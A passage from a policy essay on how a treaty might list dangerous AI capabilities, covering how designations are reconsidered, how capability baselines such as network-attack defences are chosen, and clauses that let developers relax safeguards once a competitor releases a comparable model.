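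Under the EU AI Act, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a model's designation after six months, but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons", and must wait another six months if the request fails. A similar rule would suit a treaty's findings on particular models, because new safeguards or better tests could quickly change those findings.

The choice of baseline affects which systems an entry covers. OpenAI measures new dangers against a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, so a capability does not leave the list merely because it has become common. An entry for network attack could instead refer to networks with current standard defences. As those defences improved, fewer systems would qualify, without the parties having to vote. But defences improve unevenly, and an entry based on the defences of American banks would stop covering systems that could still take over hospitals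 in poorer countries. AISI could help if it kept both an old and a current version of its simulated network, since the difference between a system's results on the two would show how much protection better defences give.

A listed ability may also become available to everyone because one developer ignores the rules. OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable system without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. The EU code drops its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one already free to download. These clauses are reasonable for a single company, because guarding a model achieves little when anyone can obtain a better one. In a treaty, such a clause would reward the first party to break the rules. The parties could reduce this incentive by removing an ability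 on this ground only after a committee review, and never at the request of the state whose developer released the system.
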